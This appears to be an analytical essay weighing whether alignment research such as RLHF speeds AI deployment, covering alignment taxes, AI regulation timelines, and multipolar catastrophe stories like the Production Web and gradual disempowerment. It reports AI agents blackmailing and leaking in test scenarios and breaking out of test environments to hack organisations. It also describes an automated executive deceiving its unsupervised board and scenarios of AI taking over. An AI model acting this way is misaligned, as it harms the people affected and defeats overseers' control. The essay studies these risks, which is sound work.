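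The two benchmarks of alignment with human preferences correlated with capability at 0.79 and 0.62. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so these benchmarks were hardly distinct from capability tests. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such capability gains as progress on safety. They also discuss the argument that "alignment" has come to mean "business alignment", or doing well at commercial tasks such as writing code and summarising documents.

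This supports Critch's first premise, that preference learning mostly makes products more usable. But the correlations compare different models, and larger models tend to do better at everything, so the correlations do not show how much a given piece of alignment research adds to capability. Measuring that requires a controlled comparison like OpenAI's.

Other kinds of alignment are easier to tell apart from capability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites a benchmark on which honesty did not correlate with general ability. It also finds that alignment behaviours share a common factor, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on others. The link was weaker in OpenAI's data, where Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.11 between alignment tests, though that was more than chance would produce.

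*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' knowledge scores with their behaviour in simulated jobs. More knowledgeable models tended to complete more tasks (correlation 0.60) but were worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). In a larger set of 40 models, the correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks shrank to −0.16, and the change could be due to chance. Models with similar knowledge still differed in safety. Making a model more capable did not reliably stop it from blackmailing people, so research on preventing blackmail is less likely to be product development labelled as safety research.

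### The case for a negative tax

Some alignment researchers want to search deliberately for methods with a negative tax, which make a system both safer and more capable. They argue that competition will push companies towards more capable AI whatever safety researchers do. The ideal method would therefore remove the danger and improve the product so much that companies would have to use it to compete. They compare this to solar power, which people once chose for ethical reasons despite its high price and which, after decades of investment, is now the cheapest option in many places.

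Their main example is RLHF, because tuned models are both safer and more useful than raw ones. Critics object that a raw model that ignores instructions is neither useful nor aligned, so teaching it to follow them improves both at once. A fairer baseline would be a model trained just as hard, but only to be useful. Compared with that model, one that also refuses harmful requests is probably somewhat less useful. OpenAI's experiment partly answers this objection, since its baseline had the same amount of computing and the company's usual training. But it does not show that alignment data was the best use of that 5%. If extra coding data would have raised performance more, the performance the company gave up still counts as an alignment tax.

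Even if alignment work makes today's AI more useful, that may be weak evidence about the danger ahead, because the easiest safe version of a world-changing AI could still be much harder to build than the easiest dangerous one. People also mean different things by alignment, and the position paper *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* argues that a realistic intervention can advance alignment in one sense and work against it in another.

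The harshest criticism, which is close to Critch's, is that RLHF trains away only the bad behaviour people can recognise and makes AI more profitable, so companies build more of it. Supporters of negative alignment taxes reply that companies would push ahead anyway. This reply applies Critch's fifth premise in another setting, and it weakens the case for such research as much as the case against it.

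In the two-developer example, neither developer uses the alignment method at a tax of 20%, and both still launch. This is a reason against keeping the alignment tax high, a policy that Critch's argument might seem to favour and that Christiano compared to lobbying for a painful tax code.

### When only cautious developers pay

The opposite complaint is that, without regulation, safeguards slow only the cautious companies and let reckless ones take the lead. The reckless companies' better models would then attract more investment and help improve themselves, widening the lead. The most dangerous combination would be strong safety research with weak governance.

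The claim that safeguards slow a company down is plausible for long rounds of testing, or for safety training that stops an agent from using its tools. It is false for training like OpenAI's, which improved the product and required no extra computing. Cautious companies may also lose money by turning down profitable contracts, but safety research does not cause that loss.

A company can also be delayed without losing its lead. In the two-developer example, the cautious developer will accept a tax of at most 10%, or two months. If it starts three months ahead, it stays ahead after one such delay, but if it loses two months with every new generation of models, it falls behind in the second. The argument is therefore stronger when the delay recurs than when it comes from a single improvement in safety. People who make the argument concede that the leading companies have similar capabilities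 despite different attitudes to safety, so any such effect has been small so far.

Falling behind also might not lead to an ever-widening gap, because rivals can copy methods and hire one another's staff, even though investors favour successful companies and better models can help build their successors. The claim that a reckless leading company is more dangerous than a cautious one is easier to accept, provided the cautious company's safeguards work.

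If a rule made every company adopt the safeguards, any delay they caused would also give society some of the time that Critch wants.

The two complaints against safety research rarely both apply to the same method. If a method improves the product, reckless companies will adopt it too, and the worry is that deployment speeds up. A method that carries an alignment tax delays the companies that use it, so the worry is that reckless companies will take the lead. In the example, at a tax of 5%, only the cautious developer uses the method, and total risk falls from 4.0% to 2.3%. The research does net harm there only if helping the hasty developer get ahead adds more than 1.7 percentage points of risk.

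## What earlier deployment costs in time to prepare

Critch's third premise is that earlier deployment leaves society less time to agree on treaties and other rules for AI. Christiano's and Habryka's guesses of the time lost to ChatGPT range from one to sixteen weeks. How much this loss matters depends on what people would have done with the extra weeks.

### How research helps governance

Critch thinks present-day technical research can help humanity survive mainly by preparing for governance demands. For example, he sees Twitter's 2020 decision to keep a civic integrity policy as a response to pressure from its employees and civil society. When a company meets such a demand, it gives evidence that it can be done, which makes it harder for competitors to keep calling it impossible.

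Researchers can provide this evidence before any company does, by anticipating a demand that will arise over the next ten to thirty years and publishing methods for meeting it. This legitimises the demand, because laws and professional standards usually pass only if they look technically achievable. A company can easily argue that nobody could comply if the methods are still ten years from discovery, but that is harder to argue if the methods are one year away. When the demand arrives, companies can use the published methods. Critch considers such research the most important work a computer scientist can do for existential safety, and warns researchers not to exaggerate how complete their solutions are.

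In a comment on Critch's post, Koen Holtman, who had worked for a maker of medical equipment, doubted that a lack of technology was holding regulation back. Medical equipment companies already have to document every step of development and quality control, and a regulator can audit the records and keep a product off the market. Governments could impose the same rules on AI companies without inventing anything. If Holtman is right, governments mainly need time to get such rules through the political process, and publishing more methods will do little to make up for losing that time.

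### Research that takes years

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its earlier work on alignment theory, argues that some research takes many years of sequential work, which adding people cannot replace. That would be a reason to value delay highly.

To illustrate, he supposes that aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that take 25 years each, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, there is time to finish all the research. If a piece of work brings AGI forward by two years, the four long projects will not be finished, even if that work also completes all of the other 900 person-years.

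Soares is thinking of discoveries like general relativity, where one researcher may need years to rebuild the basic concepts. Progress sometimes has to wait for a new generation that knows the existing theory well enough to see what is wrong with it. He thinks theoretical work on minds and goals is often like this, while many people can study the behaviour of existing models at once. By that standard, RLHF looks like a poor trade because it gives up years of sequential work for progress that a larger field could have made quickly later.

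Because the example has a sharp deadline, a week appears either to make no difference or to decide whether the projects finish in time. In reality, nobody knows how much time there is to spare. Suppose that the long projects might finish anywhere from ten years before AGI to ten years after it, with every date equally likely. Bringing AGI forward by a year then lowers the chance of finishing in time by five percentage points. Bringing it forward by a week lowers the chance by about 0.1 points, and by sixteen weeks, about 1.5 points.

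Soares was writing about alignment research, which he calls humanity's biggest hope, and criticising people who justify advancing AI capabilities by saying their work advances alignment more. Critch wants the time for rules and treaties, but Soares's argument also applies to those if making them, like alignment research, involves steps that must happen one after another.

### Quiet weeks and busy weeks

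Christiano thinks losing a week matters much less, at least if it is an early one. He wrote that bringing a public awakening like ChatGPT's forward by a week did no major harm, and might even have helped, because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risks of AI. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, because only then can they study realistic cases of a model cheating to get its reward or pretending to be aligned.

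It therefore matters which weeks society loses. In an example with invented numbers, people do 1 unit of preparation per week until AI attracts wide attention, then 20 units per week until dangerous systems arrive.

| What comes earlier | Quiet weeks | Busy weeks | Change in preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and danger, both by one week | 1 fewer | No change | −1 |
| Danger only, by one week | No change | 1 fewer | −20 |
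| Attention by four weeks, danger by one | 4 fewer | 3 more | +56 |

In the last row, the earlier launch leaves society better prepared, even though dangerous systems arrive sooner. But Soares's long projects lose a week in all three rows, because they depend only on how much time remains. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether many people can do the most important preparation late, or whether a few people have to start it early.

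Soares argues that even if far more researchers take up alignment once dangerous systems are close, they won't have enough years for the long projects. He expects little time between the first such systems and disaster, because several groups will make the same discoveries, security will be poor, and excited people will convince themselves that it is safe to continue.

Christiano also argues that holding back RLHF creates an overhang, a gap between what AI can do and what people realise it can do. If models stay awkward to use, people underestimate them for longer, so progress is slower at first but speeds up abruptly when people discover their mistake. Slower growth in spending now can likewise leave room for faster growth later, so Christiano would rather have world-changing AI arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion. He thinks these effects cancel most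 of the benefit of delay.

The delay would still have some benefit. The size of the overhang also depends on what the delay holds back. The overhang grows every month if companies keep training larger models and lack only the tools for making them useful, but it grows more slowly if weaker sales also slow that training. A sudden jump would also do less damage if governments had used the delay to pass rules, as Critch hopes they would.

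### Alignment research as an aid to regulation

Alignment research may make up for some of the preparation time that regulators lose when it speeds up deployment. Nisan argued that better alignment techniques legitimise demands for safer products, which is the same role Critch gives to work on fairness or interpretability. Nisan added that developers may need to learn to serve one person well before they can serve several. Once they know how to build an agent that does what one person wants, they could build one that helps two people draw up a contract within limits set by a third, though careless alignment might not be good enough for this.

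Shah's argument about AI systems that pose as humans also applies to other demands. He expects most of these demands to be for a vaguely described property, such as fairness. Developers would need preference learning to train a system to have that property, and robustness research to make sure the system keeps it in new situations. Critch scored both areas 1 out of 10.

Recent laws partly support Shah. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required chatbots to tell users they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). A company can probably comply by showing a notice on the screen, without any training, which fits Holtman's view better.

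A law that New York's governor signed in October 2026 is closer to what Shah described. It restricts chatbots from giving minors emotionally manipulative or sycophantic answers, or encouraging suicide, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Nobody can write a formula for sycophancy, so companies will probably need examples and training to comply. New York is also considering whether to require emergency shutdown of advanced models that act out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Even Holtman would probably agree that this needs technical work. He wanted more research on corrigibility (keeping AI systems open to correction) because he saw no low-tech alternative.

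Filan objected that Critch seemed to treat governance demands as good by default, when many are bad. Established companies can capture a regulator and get rules that are lenient for them and strict for newcomers. People who know little about an activity may also restrict legitimate forms of it. Research that makes demands feasible can help bad rules pass as well as good ones.

Filan still thought that giving more people a say over AI companies would probably improve existential safety. Almost everyone wants humanity to survive, and outsiders may be less biased about the dangers of a company's technology than its own board and staff are. But he thought how that control works matters more than how many people share it.

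Critch and Filan also disagreed about the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. Critch valued it despite its faults because governments can amend an existing law without first arguing about whether to regulate at all. He accepted Filan's conclusion that researchers should work on the demands that are actually legitimate.

### Rules before and after ChatGPT

In 2020, Critch observed that almost no public rules governed what an AI company could build in its own laboratory. Drug companies, by contrast, needed authorisation to develop a virus, had to follow standard safety procedures, and faced outside audits. The table lists the main rules and talks since then, before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

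| Date | Step | Time from ChatGPT's release |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act | 19 months before |
| November 2021 | EU governments' draft adds an article on general-purpose AI | 12 months before |
| June 2023 | European Parliament proposes detailed duties for the underlying models | 6 months after |
| December 2023 | EU institutions agree on the Act | 12 months after |
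| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 32 months after |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect | 37 months after |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties | 44 months after |
| September 2026 | The US and China agree to a dialogue and an incident channel | 46 months after |
| January 2027 | New York's and Illinois's laws take effect | 49 months after |

The EU started work on regulating AI well before mass deployment. Pingen (2023), in *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, traces the proposed AI Act back to a 2020 Commission paper. The proposal regulated AI by its use, with strict duties for software that screens job applicants and none for spam filters. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because one model can serve thousands of uses.

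Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute and others warned about the gap in August 2021. The draft that November contained a new article on general-purpose AI, as Sidley's *EU Council Publishes Changes to Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal* noted at the time. EU governments adopted a common position six days after ChatGPT's release, but its general-purpose provision was not a response to ChatGPT. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported that earlier drafts already contained the provision. It was modest and left the Commission to adapt the obligations later.

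The EU's detailed rules for general-purpose AI came after ChatGPT. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. The Parliament's text of June 2023 was the first to take full account of general-purpose AI. These rules were among the most controversial parts of the final negotiations, which ended with a 36-hour session. Every provider of general-purpose AI now has to publish a summary of its training data, and providers of the most capable models also have to test them and report serious incidents.

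The Commission could not enforce these duties until a year after they began. The European Commission explains that it can now demand information and access to a model, order a company to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover. In December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, whose agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission said it had so far sent only requests for information. The Act exempts research activities, so these cases may show how far it applies inside the private laboratories that worried Critch.

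The American state laws came later but took less time. New York's RAISE Act passed the legislature in June 2025 and takes effect in January 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois adds independent audits, according to The Paypers. New York also requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). This comes close to the oversight Critch wanted for systems a company has not released.

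International rules have made the least progress. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI, human rights and democracy in May 2024, but the US and China have only agreed to talk. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement. President Trump had said beforehand he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

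Even an incident channel requires several steps that must happen in sequence. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. The EU's AI law took more than five years from proposal to enforcement. Adding diplomats would not remove the wait for domestic laws, so part of Soares's argument applies to treaties too.

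### Did deployment prompt the rules?

None of these duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect within 32 months of ChatGPT's release. This fits both Critch's worry that companies release systems before society has rules for them and the opposite view, that governments act only once people can see the technology.

The EU's history offers some support for the second view. EU governments produced modest provisions on general-purpose AI in the 19 months between the Commission's proposal and ChatGPT's release, and the EU then negotiated a detailed system of duties in the next 12 months. Uuk thinks ChatGPT made a known problem "politically impossible to ignore". He helped shape the rules and works for an organisation that had pressed for them, but Gstrein and colleagues also write that ChatGPT's popularity set off a debate.

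But the EU could respond within a year partly because a bill was already under negotiation. This supports Critch's point that it helps to have a law to amend, and it means some of the quiet time before ChatGPT was useful. The American states had no such head start and took about three years, but Europe and the United States differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show how much the early start mattered.

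Deployment also gave companies more to protect. Shortly before the EU's deal on the AI Act, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) argued that large technology companies had used privileged access to officials to keep out requirements for general-purpose models. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the companies won less than it feared, since the final Act did impose duties on these models. In the United States, President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a light national standard. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*.

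The order of events cannot show what would have happened if ChatGPT had come out a year later. The EU might have passed a weaker law in 2023 and then been slow to reopen it, or used the extra year to close the gap without rushing. The state laws and the US-China talks came so long after ChatGPT that later models and events could have prompted them instead.

Visible danger may also prompt governments to prepare even without mass deployment. The agents that prompted the Commission's questions in 2026 were being tested when they broke out, and VOA cites one of the same incidents to show why the US and China need a channel. If incidents like these would have alerted governments anyway, an early product launch did less to help them prepare.

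If ChatGPT brought dangerous systems forward by sixteen weeks, the top of Habryka's range, society gained time under new rules before those systems arrive only if ChatGPT brought the rules forward by more than sixteen weeks. It plausibly did so for the EU's duties on general-purpose models, since the Parliament had no comparable text before the launch and wrote its version within seven months afterward. There is much less reason to think it did so for a treaty between the US and China, because almost four years after the launch they had agreed only to a dialogue and an incident channel.

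## Can obedient AI systems still produce a catastrophe together?

Critch's fourth premise is that the hardest existential risks to resolve come from interactions among many people and many AI systems. In 2020 he gave no example of how such interactions could kill everyone. His 2021 sequel, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction even though no single person, company or machine is the cause.

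### The Production Web

The main story begins with "management assistant" software, which studies a company's cash flow, communications and staff relations and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies strike deals faster than the rest, so they increasingly trade with one another. These companies and new factories that can build almost anything from raw materials form what Critch calls a production web, which needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all the human workers, who leave with generous payoffs.

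Goods are cheap and plentiful, so most people have little to complain about. The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, and auditors lose the paper trail. Nobody can win a case against the companies, because competition law is based mainly on whether consumers benefit. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Humanity dies out as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need, gradually run out.

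Critch then changes the details of the story, but every version ends in human extinction. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep the companies' business, and governments demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Some citizens ask their governments to shut down the production web, but that would mean civil war with the companies and everyone who relies on them. In the fastest version, automated organisations that trade in a new digital currency start covering the Earth with factories early in their second year.

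Critch calls the common element a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it tends to resume after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who carries out which step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Companies that automate win business from companies that don't, whichever jobs they automate first.

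If Critch is right, aligning or closing one company may achieve little, because another will take over its role. Persuading a whole group to skip a restaurant can be easier than persuading one member to stay behind, and he suspects that changing the structure of society may likewise be easier than correcting companies one at a time. He still wants to do both, by giving every AI system a strong preference against human extinction and by reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, though he admits that nobody has worked out what level is tolerable. Some agent-agnostic processes are useful. For example, he endorses a proposal for a market in regulation, where competition would push regulators to keep up with the technology.

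### Whose wishes do the companies carry out?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, replied that the story is about ordinary misalignment, because the management assistants don't pursue the goals of the people who own or use them. Christiano agreed, and asked why any company would maximise production if its AI was aligned with its shareholders. An aligned company would also automate, trade and work at full efficiency, but the proceeds would go to people. If food and oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. Long before that, an aligned automated chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading.

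Critch answered that the board has already given up those meetings. At first the chief executive checks in regularly, and the board corrects it. Then the board finds that the meetings slow the company down and tells the chief executive to act without them. The chief executive may warn that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree, partly because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Critch considers this a failure of bargaining between people whose machines are doing what they were told.

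Christiano thought such a chief executive was a clear case of misalignment. If it behaves well only when somebody can check, and knows that its other actions will lead to its owners' deaths, it isn't trying to do what they want. The same is true if it takes their property and won't return it when asked.

The two men describe different moments in the story. The board cancels the meetings under pressure that better alignment would not remove. When the chief executive later does things it knows the board would hate, it has the wrong intent by Christiano's definition. The catastrophe requires both steps, because an assistant who tries hard to do what the employer wants keeps trying after the employer stops supervising.

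One commenter suggested that the disagreement depends on how hard the check-ins are. If a small team can correct the system in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned, and Critch's description fits. If correcting it takes a large part of the human effort that went into training it, the owners never had an aligned system. Christiano probably expects check-ins to get much harder as systems become more capable. Critch may expect them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive market.

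Another commenter pointed out that companies already serve their shareholders imperfectly, because they try to raise the share price, which can differ from what is good for them as people. An AI system could therefore faithfully serve a company whose aims conflict with its owners' survival. Critch's definition allows an institution to be a principal, so this would count as successful single-principal alignment. This argument is probably the best way to reconcile the story with obedient machines, and later writers developed it much further.

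The story is also hard to reconcile with two of Critch's other premises. He expects companies to solve single-principal alignment because customers demand it, but in the Production Web, some of the world's richest companies lose control of their own AI. He had also treated reliability as practically the only factor in deployment decisions, yet the boards in his story knowingly accept less reliable systems because they are faster. When Christiano raised the second point, Critch explained that he meant a particular threshold. A company will want its AI to be reliable enough to protect or improve its competitive position, which is a much lower standard than being reliable enough for a world in which humans survive. This makes the premises consistent but narrows the first. If industry stops at the lower standard, it will not do the work needed to get AI systems to the higher one.

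Shah compared the Production Web with a similar story by Christiano and concluded that each story needed both a failure of alignment and a failure of coordination. If either failure were absent or much less severe, the stories would not be very plausible. Critch agreed. He also agreed that, for a given release date, better alignment is good and complements better cooperation, and that easier alignment would make companies less tempted to sacrifice control for speed. So the Production Web is not in itself a reason to think that alignment research increases multipolar risk. Critch needs his earlier premises about release dates and lost time to reach that conclusion.

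### A million nearly safe decisions

Critch thought Christiano was using "aligned" as a yes-or-no property. He prefers to treat alignment as a matter of degree, because research improves it without ever making it perfect. He gave another version of his earlier calculation about an operation repeated a million times. 1^1,000,000 is 1, but 0.9999^1,000,000 is about 4 × 10^−44, so a million decisions that are each 99.99% safe are almost certain to include a disaster.

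Christiano accepted that alignment is a matter of degree, and thought it was too messy to reduce to a single number. He said the story still doesn't show aligned systems causing a catastrophe, because the systems in it are far from aligned.

The arithmetic also assumes that the decisions fail independently, which is a poor description of a million copies of one model. Suppose the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal flaw, and that all of its decisions fail if it has the flaw and none fail if it doesn't. The chance that none of the million decisions fails is then 99.99%. If a hundred unrelated models make 10,000 decisions each, and each model has the same chance of a fatal flaw, the chance is 0.9999^100, or about 99%. The true chance is probably between these figures and Critch's, because copies of a model share its flaws but meet different situations.

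However, when a model used everywhere fails, it fails everywhere at once, and there may be no working systems left to contain the damage. Independent errors tend to show up one at a time, which gives people a chance to notice and repair them. Critch's figure also leaves out this chance, because it is calculated as if every failure were final.

The annual risk of catastrophe also doesn't have to stay the same. If there is a 10% chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of surviving fifty years is about 0.5%. But if the risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the chance of surviving indefinitely is about 81%. The risk could fall like this if reasonably well-aligned AI systems help to align their successors better. Critch considered whether systems above a certain quality would converge on perfect alignment. He doubted that the range of such systems was wide, or that anyone could define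 it without considering how the people involved would bargain with one another.

Independence matters less to the Production Web, because the boards all give up control for the same reason and their errors push in one direction instead of canceling out. The figure of 0.9999 is a fair warning against treating "very nearly safe" as "safe" in a system that acts a million times, but the story depends on how strong the pressure the boards share is.

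### How fast do careful owners fall behind?

Christiano doubted that the pressure was strong. Companies that only want to grow can reinvest everything, while owners who care about people spend some of their income on them. In his example, the average saver saves 99% of income and an owner who spends on people saves 95%. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half as the economy grew 10,000-fold.

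He overstated the loss. If everyone earns the same return, wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share of income saved. When the economy has grown by a factor of G, an owner who saves a fraction s of income has the following share of the economy, relative to the original share:

G^(s/0.99 − 1)

For G = 10,000 and s = 0.95, this is 10,000^(−0.0404), or 0.69, so the share falls by only 31%. This strengthens Christiano's point. The table gives results for other savings rates.

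| Share of income saved | Share of the economy kept | Growth in own wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 10,000-fold |
| 95% | 69% | 6,900-fold |
| 90% | 43% | 4,300-fold |
| 50% | 1% | 105-fold |
| 25% | 0.1% | 10-fold |

The last row reflects Christiano's estimate that the current global savings rate is about 25%. People who kept saving at that rate would become ten times richer but own almost nothing relative to everybody else. He didn't expect this to matter much, since keeping people safe and comfortable would soon cost a tiny part of a vastly larger economy, and the money that taxes already move from high savers to low savers far exceeds the effect of such differences in saving. But owning 0.1% of the economy is reassuring only if the owners of the rest respect property rights. Christiano accepted that competition could do harm through war or insecure property, and said that people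 worried about this should discuss the treaties that would prevent it.

The calculation also assumes that careful and careless owners earn the same return. Critch's boards cancel their meetings because supervision slows the company down, which is a separate problem from the money spent on people. If supervision reduces an owner's growth rate by a tenth, the same 10,000-fold growth leaves the owner with 10,000^(−0.1), or 40%, of the original share. If it halves the growth rate, the owner keeps 1%. Christiano's reply answers the claim that machines will win because humans are expensive to feed, but it doesn't show that humans can supervise machines without falling far behind. He believed the overhead was small unless single-principal alignment turned out to be hard. An owner who can trust a system doesn't have to slow it down with constant checks.

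### Rival cultures that give up control in steps

Critch answered by describing how the pressure might build up. Imagine two cultures, A and B, that both have powerful AI and both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture starts to put efficient business ahead of those values. The change is too gradual to prompt the leaders of A and B to meet and agree to stop it. The subculture makes A more productive, until A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders are too weak to suppress the subculture, and B lets a similar one grow so that it can keep up. Power gradually passes to people who don't care much whether humanity survives, even though their AI systems do what they ask.

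Christiano asked why the subculture would outcompete people who care about humanity but also invest for the future. Critch replied that the easiest way for those people to gain influence may be to copy the subculture or invest in it. This would spread organisations that share the simple goal of pursuing power, and he thought these organisations could cooperate with one another more easily than whole societies with complicated values could.

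Christiano pointed out that this explains how a lead could grow, but not where it came from. He also didn't see why power-seeking companies would cooperate so well. An American manufacturer that freely shared its methods with Chinese competitors would lose money and shrink, so competition would favour manufacturers that keep their methods to themselves or sell them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might still lower their prices to each other if both gained. Christiano wanted a concrete example of industries cooperating across borders better than their governments do, but the exchange ended without one.

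The savings formula suggests a partial answer. If supervision takes substantial resources, the subculture can gain an advantage by skipping it, even if it isn't good at cooperating, because a modest gain in speed will compound. But this advantage depends on AI being unsafe to leave unsupervised, which is the problem alignment research tries to solve.

The Production Web also assumes that somebody always makes the most efficient change and that everybody else has to follow. One reader of the story objected that large organisations can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers sometimes rebel. Both would slow the process and give governments more time to notice it.

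### Would honest advisers be enough?

Carl Shulman, who has long written about AI risk, argued that governments would notice the danger and step in. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produced more than 40% of the world's output in 2021 and had an even larger share of its AI and computing industries. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. Honest AI advisers would tell their leaders that unregulated competition was about to kill them and everyone else.

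Each country's government could then stop any company that threatened it. Between countries, only a handful of leaders would have to agree, and they could slow down without losing their lead over smaller powers. Shulman concluded that reasonably effective single-principal alignment would eliminate a large majority of the risk. He made an exception for a world in which AI lets tiny companies or countries match the great powers before those powers can prevent it. He also thought that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks despite good advice, but probably wouldn't.

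A commenter replied with a version of the Flash War, another of Critch's stories, in which countries use automated systems to deter attacks and a malfunction sets off a war of annihilation. In the commenter's version, the AI systems sincerely try to serve their governments but are bad at military bargaining. They recommend automatic threats of retaliation, explain them openly, and convince their leaders in good faith that this is the best strategy. Then something triggers the threats. The fighting moves too fast for people to intervene, or the leaders think the machines are still better placed to fight the war than they are. The war kills everyone, even though no one betrayed anyone.

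Shulman found it implausible that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to systems so incompetent, and argued that AI powerful enough to run a war should also be able to forecast that its threats might end in disaster. The commenter answered that leaders may see AI do well at many other tasks and assume it is good at this one too, much as governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before, and that competition may discourage leaders from testing the AI thoroughly.

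This scenario supports premise 4 better than the Production Web does, because its AI systems have the right intent throughout. It depends on systems that are capable enough to be given control of weapons but bad at handling conflict with each other. Researchers can look for that combination in experiments with several agents. The scenario also exposes a gap in Shulman's argument, which requires advisers to be right as well as honest. Even good advice only helps if leaders act on it together, and the United States and China have not yet agreed on any binding limits.

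Critch told Shulman that he saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to the bottom this century, each gradually giving up control of its technology until humanity went extinct. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3% at most. Both estimates had fallen a good deal in three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were putting pressure on the industry.

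On these numbers, the multipolar catastrophe is at least three times as likely as the unipolar one. But the numbers don't separate coordination failures from alignment failures. Shulman pointed out that a rebellion of misaligned machines could easily involve software from several companies or countries, and that a company might cause one by releasing a misaligned system to get ahead of rivals who were paying for alignment. Critch's 10% would include such a catastrophe, and alignment research might have prevented it.

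### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) revived the dispute. David Krueger, who had written *ARCHES* with Critch, was a co-author. The paper argues that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI system seizing power. Economies, cultures and states now serve people partly because they need people to work, create and govern. As AI takes over those roles, these institutions will have less reason to serve human interests.

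Losses in one area can cause losses in another. A state that no longer depends on its citizens' work has less reason to listen to them. If AI systems produce most of what people read and watch, people may come to celebrate handing more decisions to AI, which speeds up the economic change. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, treats gradual disempowerment as the default outcome even if developers succeed in aligning AI with its users and makers. He thinks humans are unlikely to survive it for long.

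Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups might use AI to seize power, is less convinced. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he argues that the most persuasive versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few people in charge. People will lose their wages, he argues, but some will still own capital that aligned AI can invest for them. If AI systems earn wages, developers can make more copies until those wages barely cover the cost of running them, or governments can tax the wages. Davidson guesses that a world in which alignment is solved but every human loses power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

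His main reason resembles Shulman's. Only a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments, and he doesn't see why they would compete so fiercely that they all lose control, especially if truthful AI told them what was happening. He also thinks people can use much better AI to deal with a gradual problem as it appears. In his view, moderate misalignment may not last, because AI systems are either aligned well enough to help improve alignment further or so badly aligned that they seek power, which is the older and more familiar danger.

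Kulveit replied that those few dozen people don't control their institutions as fully as Davidson supposes. A chief executive or prime minister often serves the institution as much as they direct it, and an institution's AI will probably serve the institution's interests. British kings once decided how to spend the customs duties that officials collected for them. Officials still collect taxes in His Majesty's name, but the king now has very little say in how the money is spent.

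A commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and a later revolution removed James II. After that, and after the French executed their king, British monarchs had good reason to yield without a fight. If AI took power the same way, it would look more like a violent takeover in a few countries, followed by surrender in others, than a slow drift. Still, Kulveit's example shows that formal ownership doesn't guarantee control, which is a problem for any argument that humans will be safe because they own the shares.

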